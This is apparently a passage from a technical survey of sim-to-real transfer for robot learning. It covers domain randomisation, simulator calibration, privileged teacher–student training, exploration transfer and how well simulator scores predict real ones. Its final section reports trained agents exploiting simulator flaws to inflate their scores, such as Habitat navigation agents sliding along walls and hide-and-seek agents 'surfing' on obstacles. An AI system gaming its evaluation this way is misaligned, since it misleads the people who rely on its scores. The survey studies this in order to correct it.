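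$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\big[V^\pi_{\xi}\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of parameters and $V^\pi_\xi$ is the policy's value in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. For the humanoid with accelerometers on its feet, the developers shifted joint position readings by up to 0.01 radians, added up to 0.2 kilograms to the body and scaled friction by factors from 0.1 to 1.

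*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* also uses a different measure of success from the performance gap. It subtracts the trained policy's real-world value from that of the best possible policy in the real world. The delivery robot parked at its charger has a performance gap of zero, but by this measure it falls short by at least the 9 points an hour that route A would have earned.

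Randomisation makes a policy cautious. Suppose the braking robot's engineers vary the sensing delay between 0 and 0.1 seconds. If collisions are penalised heavily enough and the policy can't infer the delay, it has to brake at a reading of at least 0.6 metres. With no delay, the robot then stops 15 centimetres from the wall instead of 5. This loss in performance is small here, but it increases with the range of each parameter. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, note that wide ranges also slow training, and that randomisation usually varies only fixed parameters, so it can't represent every kind of difference in dynamics.

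Randomisation also needs a relevant parameter to vary. The point-shaped robot in Deng and colleagues' simulator has no legs, so no friction setting can make it lose its balance. Engineers can partly make up for this by imitating the missing effects, but they have to know which ones to imitate. COMPASS imitated effects of legs, such as a 20% chance of a foot slipping, and did much better in both tasks than randomised actions alone.

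### Calibrating the simulator to real data

Calibration uses measurements from the real robot to find the right parameter values instead of covering a range of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes it as Bayesian inference. With $D$ for the recorded real data,

$$p(\xi \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \xi)\, p(\xi).$$

The prior $p(\xi)$ encodes what the engineers already know, such as values from a motor's datasheet. The likelihood $p(D \mid \xi)$ is high when a simulator with parameters $\xi$ reproduces the recording.

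Bjelonic and colleagues look for a single best set of parameter values instead. They hang the robot in the air and move all its joints back and forth at rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters, compare the joint positions with the recording, and use an evolutionary search to reduce the error. Each joint has four parameters (inertia, two kinds of friction, and an offset in its position reading), and the whole robot shares one delay, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters. They report that the resulting policies, trained without randomising joint dynamics, worked on three main robots and ten others, and that the four-legged ANYmal used 32% less energy to cover a given distance than with earlier methods. Both the calibration and a new energy term in the reward contributed to this saving.

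More data doesn't help if it can't distinguish one set of simulator parameters from another. Bjelonic and colleagues show that multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and controller settings by the same number leaves its motion unchanged, so no recording of joint positions can separate them. They therefore take the controller settings as known. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) describes a method that chooses movements to reveal as much as possible about the unknown parameters. Unitree's four-legged Go2 and its G1 humanoid tracked commands more accurately with this method than with domain randomisation or simpler calibration.

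Hanging the robot in the air avoids contact forces that the engineers can't measure, but the recording then contains no information about contact with the ground. Bjelonic and colleagues still randomise ground friction, pushes and terrain. A calibrated simulator also goes out of date as gears wear, motors heat up and batteries drain.

If the simulator's equations have the wrong form, no parameter values will fix them, but engineers can train a small network to correct the simulator. *Physical AI* describes a method called ASAP, which records the real robot running a policy and learns a correction to each simulated action so that the simulated motion matches the recording. In tests between two simulators and on a real G1 humanoid, policies trained with ASAP followed agile whole-body motions more accurately than those trained with calibration, randomisation or a learned correction to the simulator's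 dynamics.

Matching simulated and real motions moment by moment requires the robot's exact position and speed, which are usually measured with cameras around the room. Dao and Fern avoid this by comparing overall distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and actions, which the robot records itself. For each joint, they sort the simulated and the real values and compare the two lists in order. If the simulated angles are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 radians and the real ones are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the sorted differences are all 0.1. They then adjust the simulator to reduce the average difference. Less than five minutes of data from the real robot was enough to substantially reduce its drift, including when it walked on two legs.

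Sorting discards the order of events, and comparing each joint separately ignores how the joints move together. Two gaits could have identical distributions for every joint even if the legs moved in step in one and alternately in the other. Dao and Fern argue that their corrections do little to change how the joints move together, because the robot's build and controller largely determine it. That seems reasonable for small corrections to a gait that already works.

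### Aligning simulated and real features

Alignment changes the feature map rather than the raw observations. It trains an encoder, a network that turns observations into a short list of numbers, to produce similar distributions from simulated and real data, and the policy runs on the encoder's output. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a related method that uses learned features like these to estimate the size of the gap between simulation and reality during training, although the paper's experiments are preliminary.

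Forcing two distributions to match can create errors when the situations differ in frequency. Suppose half of the simulated camera images contain an obstacle but only a tenth of the real ones do. An encoder whose outputs match perfectly must represent many clear corridors as blocked.

ASTRA reduces this risk by matching how the encoded state changes after each action, not just how often each state occurs. Deng and colleagues assume that engineers know how to convert a real state into a simulated one. For the NAO, the conversion reduces about 30 numbers to a position and a velocity. A steady robot and one about to fall after a sharp turn can then have the same simulated state, even though they need different actions. ASTRA's encoder therefore takes a history of states and actions as input, which can help tell the two apart.

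For the maze, the team recorded 50 real runs and turned them into 200 by rotating and shifting them. They put the simulator into each recorded state, repeated the real action and noted how the simulated outcome differed from the real one. One network learned to correct the simulator's next state and to predict the real reward and its own next encoded state. The team trained a second encoder on the full real state and aligned its output with that of the first. The policy trained in the corrected simulator and used the second encoder on the robot.

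The results in the table are good, but they don't show how much the alignment contributed, because Deng and colleagues did not test the method with only the alignment step removed. They tested the other parts in a simulated maze, where the full method succeeded in 40% of trials. Without reward prediction, it succeeded in 29%, close to the 27% for NAS, which only corrects the next state. They also warn that a history may not be enough when the simulator leaves out too much.

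### Dropping what the robot cannot measure

The simplest remedy is to remove a feature from the policy's inputs. The designers of the ant, for example, exclude its horizontal position by default, although the simulator computes it exactly. This encourages movement that works the same way everywhere. Engineers can also replace a feature with one that differs less between simulator and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues report that many robotics teams use depth images instead of colour images for this reason.

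This fails when the missing feature matters for choosing an action. In a simulated test, Deng and colleagues trained policies in reduced versions of a humanoid and then ran them on the full version. The most reduced version left out the arms, torso and centre of mass. Without corrections from real data, policies trained in it lasted at most 63 steps, even with wide randomisation. Restoring the positions and velocities of all the joints made every method more stable, and adding the centre of mass brought a smaller improvement.

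A robot can sometimes infer a dropped feature from recent observations. Training a student policy to imitate a teacher with privileged information relies on this. Dropping a feature from the policy's input does not change the reward, so any penalty that uses the feature still applies.

### Adding real data to training

Engineers can train on real and simulated data together, or train in the simulator first and continue on the robot. In Deng and colleagues' maze, continuing on the robot raised success only from 27% to 31%, and the same real data was much more useful for correcting the simulator. *Physical AI* reports a similar result for a world model, a simulator learned from data. Refining the world model with real runs raised a robot's success rate by 39.2 percentage points over its original policy, and did 11.6% better than fine-tuning the policy directly on the successful runs from the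 same data.

Restricting how much of the policy can change can make fine-tuning safer. *SLowRL* (2026) adjusts walking and jumping policies with rank-1 updates. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but a rank-1 update to it has only 512 numbers, one for each input and output. The change to each weight is the product of the numbers for its input and output. This was enough to adapt the policies, and it helped prevent jerky movements and the loss of safe behaviour learned in the simulator. Updating the policy but not the critic left a significant error, so the critic's value estimates also needed correcting.

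Stored successor features also need correcting when the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones. In *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021) treat values from the old environment as noisy measurements of the values in the new one. Their statistical model combines the old and new values, giving the old ones less weight the more the two environments differ. The method assumes that both environments use the same feature map. They tested it on benchmark environments.

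Learning on the robot also requires computing the reward there. The hospital robot would need to count its own close passes during training, even though the deployed policy could run without that feature.

### Using the simulator to learn how to explore

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, give the simulator and the real world separate feature maps. Their features describe how the world changes, not what the designers care about. In each environment, the probability of the next state $s'$ is a weighted sum of $d$ features:

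$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \mu_h(s'),$$

where $h$ is the step number and $\mu_h$ holds the weights. For example, a pushed puck might either slide or stick. In the simulator, a certain push has the features (0.8, 0.2), meaning an 80% chance of sliding, while in reality it has (0.7, 0.3). The learner knows the simulator's feature map $\phi^s$ but not the real one, $\phi^r$.

The theory rests on four assumptions:

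- The two environments have the same states, actions, rewards and starting point, and their next-state probabilities never differ by more than $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$. In the puck example the difference is 0.1.
- Both environments have the weighted-sum form above.
- Some policy can reach every direction in the simulator's feature space, with $\lambda^*$ measuring how easily.
- The family of functions that the learner uses to estimate values is rich enough for both environments.

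An older result guarantees that the simulator's best policy loses at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ in reality over $H$ steps. Finding a better policy can be extremely slow. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a task like a combination lock, in which the simulator and the real environment behave identically until the last step. To learn which policy is best, the learner must choose action 1 at every step before the last. With two actions and 20 steps, random choices do this about once in 524,288 attempts. The simulator's best policy always chooses action 2, so running it in the real environment with some random variation doesn't help.

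However, a policy trained in the simulator can learn to reach that last step, because everything before it is the same in the simulator and the real world. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore train a set of exploration policies that together cover the simulator's features at every step. In the real world, the learner follows one of these policies up to a chosen step and then acts at random. It uses the collected data to estimate values, derives a new policy from them, and keeps the better of this policy and the best one from the simulator.

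The random actions matter because two environments can behave almost identically and still have very different feature maps. Data that covers every simulated feature may miss a real one. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the exploration policies nevertheless get close enough to the relevant real states for a short run of random actions to reach them. If

$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le \frac{\lambda^*}{64\, d\, H A^3},$$

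where $A$ is the number of actions, the method finds a policy within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of real episodes it needs grows in proportion to $d^2H^{16}/\epsilon^8$, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is an exponential improvement over the alternatives in the combination-lock task, but doubling $H$ still multiplies the bound by 65,536.

The theorem requires an extremely accurate simulator. With 4 features, 4 actions and 20 steps, $\lambda^*$ can't exceed 0.25, so $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ must be below about 0.0000008. At that accuracy, the older guarantee already puts the simulator's best policy within 0.0006 points of the best real one, out of a possible 20. The theorem therefore proves that exploration can remove a small remaining loss, but it does not cover a simulator so inaccurate that its policies fail outright.

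Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies in a simulator with randomised friction and noisy observations, then used them to collect data for a policy that learned on a real robot arm. The arm had to push a puck to the edge of a table, and the learned policy succeeded in all 6 runs. Fine-tuning the simulator's best policy on the same arm failed in all 6 runs, although that policy had also trained with randomisation. The exploration policies pushed the puck more successfully, so the learner had more useful data.

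Unlike the version in the theorem, this practical version rewards the exploration policies for behaving differently from each other as well as for doing the task, and it does not use $\phi^s$. The experiment supports the idea of transferring exploration, but it doesn't test what happens when a sensor is missing, because the policies received the same four numbers in the simulator and on the arm, the positions of the gripper and the puck. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open the question of visual differences and whether the strict condition on $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is necessary.

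Later work has used simulators to guide real-world learning in other ways. The 2025 method that chooses informative movements on the Go2 and G1 also explores, but to calibrate the simulator. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses simulation to guide fine-tuning on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues list exploration transfer as a remedy but give no figures for it, and Deng and colleagues did not test it on the NAO.

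## Training with information that exists only in the simulator

When a feature gap can't be closed, privileged information can still help during training. Engineers can give it to the critic, to a teacher whose actions a student imitates, or to a teacher whose internal summary of the situation a student learns to estimate.

### A critic with the full simulator state

A privileged critic and a policy (the "actor") without privileged information form an asymmetric actor-critic, a design that Lee credits to a 2017 paper by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues. Training repeats four steps:

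1. The policy chooses actions from its observations, and the simulator records the rewards.
2. The critic uses the full state at each step to estimate the return that will follow.
3. The training program subtracts this estimate from the return that actually followed. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if the action turned out better than expected.
4. The program makes actions with positive advantages more likely under the same observations, and actions with negative advantages less likely. It also corrects the critic's estimates.

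Suppose the hospital robot often passes a parked trolley, and 10% of the time a person is standing behind it, out of the robot's view. A critic without privileged information must give the same estimate whether or not the person is there, so the advantage is low in most runs with a person, even if the robot acted sensibly. A critic that receives the person's position predicts a lower return for those runs from the start, so the advantage depends less on luck and more on the robot's choice of action.

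The policy gets the same observation in both cases, so it has to use the same speed in both. Training pushes it towards the speed with the best average reward. Suppose that the penalty for hitting a person equals the reward for ten deliveries, as in the hospital's original weights, and that a robot at full speed hits everyone who is behind the trolley. The average penalty for a pass at full speed then equals the reward for one delivery. Slowing down adds a few seconds, so the policy learns to slow down.

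This design is still in use. BFM-Zero used privileged information for its value estimates, and *TAME-Nav* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave the critic of a four-legged robot the true positions, velocities and sizes of up to five moving obstacles. However, the policy must still learn by trial and error from its own observations. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) explains that this can be impractical when the observations are large, such as camera images, or when rewards are rare. Many engineers therefore train a teacher first.

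### Copying a teacher's actions

*Learning by Cheating*, a 2019 paper by Dian Chen and colleagues, gave its name to a two-stage method for training self-driving cars. As Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) describe in *LEAD*, engineers first build an expert driver, either a trained policy or a set of hand-written rules. The expert plans from the simulator's exact state, including the map layout, so it makes no perception errors. The engineers then train a student to reproduce the expert's actions from camera images and other sensor data. The student doesn't need rewards or trial and error, because every recorded moment includes the expert's action.

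In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the student learns only from situations the teacher got into. A small mistake can take the student somewhere the teacher never went, where it has no examples to follow. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the student act and records what the teacher would have done at each step. A simulator makes this easy, since the teacher can read the exact state wherever the student ends up.

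*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) compares training a student on labelled decisions from the teacher's runs with training it on labelled decisions from its own. The task is for a robot arm to push objects aside until it can grasp a particular one, while the arm itself blocks the camera's view. The student succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes when trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's runs, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number from its own runs. Using four times as many labels from the teacher's runs raised success only to 78.8%.

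### Estimating the teacher's summary

Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced rapid motor adaptation (RMA) for legged robots in 2021. In RMA, the student learns to estimate a short list of numbers in which the teacher summarises the privileged information, instead of copying the teacher's actions directly.

*HEFT* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure for a humanoid robot 175 centimetres tall, which a person controls by moving while wearing a virtual-reality headset and trackers. The robot has to carry loads without receiving their weight as an input, and the trackers' readings drift and lag. Training has three stages.

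First, a network $E_p$ compresses the privileged information into 256 numbers:

$$z_t = E_p(S_{\text{clean},t},\, S_{\text{priv},t}).$$

$S_{\text{clean}}$ is a cleaned-up version of the person's movements that is too slow to compute for live control. $S_{\text{priv}}$ contains simulator quantities such as the load, contacts and randomised physics. The teacher receives the robot's own observations and $z_t$, and learns by trial and error.

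Next, a second network $E_a$, the adapter, learns to estimate the same 256 numbers from the robot's recent measurements and the raw tracker data:

$$\hat z_t = E_a(S_{\text{prop},t},\, S_{\text{raw},t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}} = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_2^2.$$

The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the teacher's summary. The measurements $S_{\text{prop}}$ include past joint positions and commands, which can reveal a load indirectly, for instance when the arms sag below the commanded position.

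Finally, reinforcement learning trains the student policy in the simulator, with $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$. Only the adapter and the student run on the robot.

The real robot walked and squatted with 24 kilograms in its hands. The simulated robot completed 90% of motions with 25 kilograms and 75% with 30. These results show that the design works on a large robot. Liu and colleagues compared ways of choosing training loads and handling the tracker data, but they did not test the adapter separately, so it is unclear how much the adapter contributes.

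Zhang and colleagues combine a privileged critic with a teacher's 16-number summary. The student estimates this summary from about 0.9 seconds of noisy laser scans and other measurements. The team's robot completed all 20 real-world navigation trials, with one minor contact.

### Why the student learns an average

A student can't reproduce a teacher's decision if it depends on something the student can't observe or infer. Let $o$ be the student's observation and $a_T$ the teacher's action. The student has to choose one action $a$ for each $o$, and its expected squared error is

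$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_T - a)^2 \mid o\big] = \big(a - \mathbb{E}[a_T \mid o]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a_T \mid o).$$

The student controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when $a$ equals the teacher's average action for that observation. The second term measures how much the teacher's action varies among situations that look the same to the student. A bigger network or more examples can't remove this error, which causes the imitation gap (the difference between the teacher's performance and the student's).

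Suppose the teacher stops when there is a person behind the trolley and otherwise drives past at 1.5 metres per second. With a person there 10% of the time, the student's best answer is

$$0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.35 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The student drives at 1.35 metres per second every time. If the person steps out 10 centimetres in front of the robot, and the robot slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, it hits them at 1.15 metres per second. From 0.5 metres per second, it would stop in 5 centimetres. But the teacher never creeps past at that lower speed, so doing so has an expected squared error of 0.925 relative to the teacher's speed, compared with 0.2025 for driving at 1.35. Training on imitation alone therefore moves the student away from the safer behaviour.

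Other measures of error lead to different mistakes. With absolute error, the best answer is the median of the teacher's actions, so the student always drives at 1.5 metres per second. A student that learns the probability of each action would stop 10% of the time, whether or not anyone is there. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' student learns probabilities and then takes the most likely action, so in this example it would also drive at full speed.

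RMA's squared error also produces averages, but of summaries instead of actions. If the robot's history looks the same with an empty basket as with a full one, the adapter's best estimate lies between the two summaries. The teacher may never have trained with such a summary, so its policy could respond badly. Liu and colleagues' last stage helps because the student learns from rewards how to act on the estimates it will receive.

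According to Mammadov and colleagues, the gap can be zero when the teacher's extra information makes no difference to its action once the student's observation is known. This holds if the teacher ignores the extra information or if the student can work it out.

They also cite a bound on how much return the student can lose if its actions differ from the teacher's by an average of $\varepsilon$:

$$V_{\pi_T} - V_{\pi_S} \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

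where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. The square in the denominator reflects how early mistakes lead to later ones. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about $28{,}000\,R_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Two policies' returns can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00005. Where the student can't tell important situations apart, no amount of training may get it that low.

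### Limiting a driving expert

The student's errors can also shrink if the teacher gives up some of its privileges. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They started from PDM-Lite, an expert driver made of hand-written rules, which uses the exact position and motion of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. They removed or restricted information that the student's sensors don't provide:

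- The expert ignores vehicles and pedestrians outside the student's camera view, taking account of their size, the weather and the time of day.
- It responds only to traffic lights within the camera's view.
- Its speed stays at or below both the posted limit and the typical speed of nearby traffic, because the student isn't told the limit and sees signs only now and then.

They also made the expert more cautious where the student's perception is less precise. The expert brakes near visible hazards even when exact velocities predict no collision, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching vehicles as larger than they are.

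The main comparison used the same student network and the same amount of training data from each expert, with three training runs each. The driving score is the share of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. With the limited expert, the student's score rose from 22.51 to 34.05 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres, it rose from 83.56 to 84.94. More infractions can accumulate on long routes, which probably explains much of the difference between the two gains. Because the comparison tested all the changes to the expert together, it doesn't show which mattered most.

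The expert's own driving score hardly changed, staying at 73 on Longest6 v2 and going from 97.0 to 96.8 on Bench2Drive. On Longest6 v2, the share of the route completed fell from 100% to 93%, so fewer or milder infractions must have made up for less progress. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes the expert completed without any infraction rose from 92.3% to 96.6%.

The route information was also mismatched, because the expert followed a detailed path while the student received a single target point ahead. The student tended to steer straight for that point, even when an obstacle was in the way. Nguyen and colleagues changed the network to combine the target point with the sensor data earlier, and then gave it the previous and next points too.

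| Student training | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Limited expert | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Limited expert, target point combined earlier | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Limited expert, three target points | 42.13 | 89.29 |

Limiting the expert accounts for 59% of the total improvement on the long routes but only 24% on the short ones. A larger network, more data and more sensors later raised the student's scores to 62 on the long routes and 95.2 on the short ones. The student completed 86.8% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, about ten points below the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this gap largely to behaviour cloning, since the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

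They also tested a camera-only version of the student on recordings of real driving. Adding CARLA data to its training raised its score from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, closing about 11% of the gap to the human reference driver; from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIM v2, closing about 13% of the gap to a privileged planner; and from 7.51 to 7.76 on a Waymo benchmark of rare and dangerous situations, closing about 42% of the gap to the human reference driver.

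These gains don't show that a limited expert produces better real-world driving. The team used only CARLA's perception labels, such as which objects are in an image, and left out the expert's driving because its style differs from human driving. The student also never controlled a real car in these tests.

In the trolley example, removing hidden people from a rule-based teacher's inputs would make matters worse. The teacher would always treat the corridor as clear and drive at 1.5 metres per second. The student could copy this perfectly, with an imitation gap of zero, and would hit the person at a higher speed than before. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this kind of failure at least partly by writing extra caution into the rules. A teacher that learns from rewards could learn to be cautious on its own, because it would sometimes hit someone it couldn't see.

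### Learning what teacher and student share

Mammadov and colleagues' method, RAIL, trains a teacher of this kind without requiring engineers to list which information the student lacks. It uses separate encoders for the teacher's and student's observations and trains them to produce similar encodings of the same state. A single policy trains on the teacher's encodings and runs on the student's.

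The encoders learn mainly by matching pairs. From a batch of $N$ simulated states, the training program takes the teacher's encoding $z_i^T$ of one state and compares it with the student's encodings of all of them. Half of the loss for that state is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^T \cdot z_i^S / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^N \exp(z_i^T \cdot z_j^S / \tau)},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of teacher and student. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar encodings. Take two states and $\tau = 1$. If each state's two encodings are identical and have no overlap with the other state's, the loss is 0.31. If the encoders give everything the same encoding, it is 0.69. The encoders therefore can't succeed by discarding everything. A fact that only the teacher knows doesn't help to match the pairs, so they have no reason to keep it.

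Two further terms in the loss bring matching encodings closer together and keep encoder updates from suddenly changing the policy's behaviour. Training alternates between the encoders and the policy. The encoders stay fixed while the policy learns from rewards, because training them on rewards would lead the teacher's encoder to include the privileged information again.

Mammadov and colleagues tested RAIL on four simulated tasks:

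- Corners: find a target in one of the four corners of a 9-by-9 grid. Only the teacher knows which corner.
- TunnelVision: cross a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, while the student sees only the three in front.
- CollectHealth: collect five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, while the student uses a camera.
- QuarterCheetah: run as fast as possible. The teacher receives joint positions and velocities, while the student sees only the right half of each image of the runner.

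The table shows the student's performance, averaged over five training runs. The first three columns are success rates and the last is a total reward.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Rewards plus agreement with the teacher (COSIL) | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
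| Penalise the teacher for actions that are hard to copy (SITT) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Rewards only, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

In Corners, behaviour cloning did about as well as picking one corner at random. A student that doesn't know the target needs to visit the corners in turn, which takes at most 28 of the 60 moves allowed. A fully informed teacher never demonstrates this, because it goes straight to the target in four moves. RAIL's teacher can't go straight to the target. When Mammadov and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoding, it was right 25.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The network could predict the agent's position perfectly.

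The limited teacher's strategy of visiting the corners in turn has the same success rate as going straight to the goal, 1.00, but it takes 16 moves on average, four times as many.

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as their teachers, students trained with the four older teacher-based methods matched or nearly matched the teachers, so the missing information was a main cause of those methods' failures. When the researchers let rewards change RAIL's encoders, the Corners teacher still scored 1.00, but the student's score fell to 0.28.

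Learning from rewards without a teacher was as successful as RAIL on both grid tasks, so RAIL's advantage over this method appeared only with camera images. Some of RAIL's lead on QuarterCheetah may come from how well each training run went. RAIL's teacher scored 2,628, while the unrestricted teacher used for behaviour cloning and DAgger scored 2,187, even though extra information can't lower the best achievable score. Training for the unrestricted teacher and for the student without a teacher became unstable at the usual learning rate, so Mammadov and colleagues used a fifteenth of RAIL's rate for both.

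RAIL's encoders can also be reused. After learning one version of CollectHealth, Mammadov and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a new policy to collect a different kind of object, using only the teacher's observations. The student scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when they retrained everything. They haven't tested RAIL on a physical robot, and they don't guarantee that the student can reproduce the teacher's policy exactly.

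### Limits, memory or more sensors

Limiting the teacher is unnecessary if the student can recover the missing information from its past observations. If the hospital robot saw someone walk behind the trolley three seconds ago, a student with memory can stop, just as the teacher does. It can still drive at full speed when nobody went there, whereas a teacher limited to the current camera image would slow down every time.

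Memory helped the student in Boyalakuntla and colleagues' robot-arm experiments. Every object is visible to the camera before the arm starts moving, so the student's history contains useful information about objects that later disappear from view. In simulation, the student succeeded in 90.7% of scenes with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and in 85.8% without one. The teacher, which always had every object's location, succeeded in 96.7%. Even without the recurrent network, the student received a simulated prediction of how the scene would develop and the time since each object was last visible, so the comparison may understate the value of memory.

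Memory can't help the robot detect a person who was already behind the trolley when the robot arrived. Lee points out that if the history contains no informative measurements, the student needs a robust response or additional sensors. A camera on the hospital ceiling could show whether anyone is there, so the robot could stop for people and otherwise keep its full speed. Without the camera, slowing to 0.5 metres per second along 3 metres of corridor takes 6 seconds instead of 2. At 20 trolleys an hour, this adds 80 seconds of delay per hour, which may be a much smaller burden than the expense of installing cameras.

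In CARLA, adding a laser scanner to a student with all-round cameras raised its score on the long routes from 43 to 52. Adding radar instead also raised it to 52, but adding both raised it only to 54, probably because the two sensors supplied much of the same information.

Sensing can also take time. On a real robot, the fully informed teacher had to withdraw the arm an average of 16.8 times per trial so that the camera could see all the objects. It succeeded in 38 of 40 trials and took 193 seconds on average. The student, which worked from partial views and memory, succeeded in 36 of 40 and took 67 seconds.

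Engineers can combine these approaches by limiting the teacher to what the student could infer from its whole history. The teacher in TAME-Nav nearly does this. It receives tracks of moving obstacles, and when an obstacle disappears from view, its track continues at the last estimated velocity until the track expires. A teacher like this would stop for someone who had just walked behind the trolley. If it also learned from rewards in a simulator where previously unseen people sometimes step out, it could learn to slow down at the other trolleys.

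## Policies that exploit simulator flaws, and whether simulator scores predict real ones

Training adjusts a policy to raise its score in the simulator, whatever the policy observes. That score is the policy's real score plus an error, $\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$, so a policy can score higher either because it performs better in the real world or because $e(\pi)$ is larger.

Suppose 1,000 candidate policies would all score 10 in reality, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest simulated score will be about 13.2, though that policy would still score 10 in reality. With a million candidates, the highest simulated score rises to about 14.9, because a wider search finds larger errors even when the simulator is equally accurate. Training also finds these errors faster than random sampling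 would, because each update builds on earlier changes that raised the simulated score.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit that error by visiting the transition repeatedly. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) recall two older cases of exploitation in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve ways of walking instead grew tall, fell over and somersaulted. Agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek exploited the physics engine to "surf" on top of obstacles.

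### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Kadian and colleagues studied a less obvious flaw in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces used for a 2019 navigation competition. The agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a goal, given as a distance and a direction. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn or stop, and succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. A second measure, SPL, also rewards short routes. It is zero for a failed run, and otherwise the length of the shortest route divided by that of the route taken.

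When an agent in Habitat walked into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines do this because it makes human control smoother. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a recorded route could cut through a wall and be shorter than any real route. Trained agents learned to exploit sliding, but a real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact.

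To find out how much this mattered, the team tested nine navigation models in a real room and in a virtual copy of it. They set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in the 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each with a 3D camera and imported the scans into Habitat. Each model ran each of five trips per arrangement three times, both in Habitat and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. That came to 810 runs, and the 405 on the robot took about 40 hours.

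The team summarised the results with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. If model $i$ scores $s_i$ in the simulator and $r_i$ in reality, and bars mark averages over the models,

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}}.$$

The correlation coefficient between simulated and real scores is 1 when the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when there is no linear relation. With the competition's settings, it was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for success weighted by path length (SPL). All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in Habitat, while their real success rates varied widely, so the simulated success rate could hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. When the models were ranked by SPL,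 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between Habitat and the real room.

Kadian and colleagues then tried Habitat with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, keeping the nine models and the real results fixed. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and cut the number of reversed pairs to 5.

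Averages of their SPL figures for the virtual and real room show what sliding did:

| Models | Habitat, sliding on | Habitat, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

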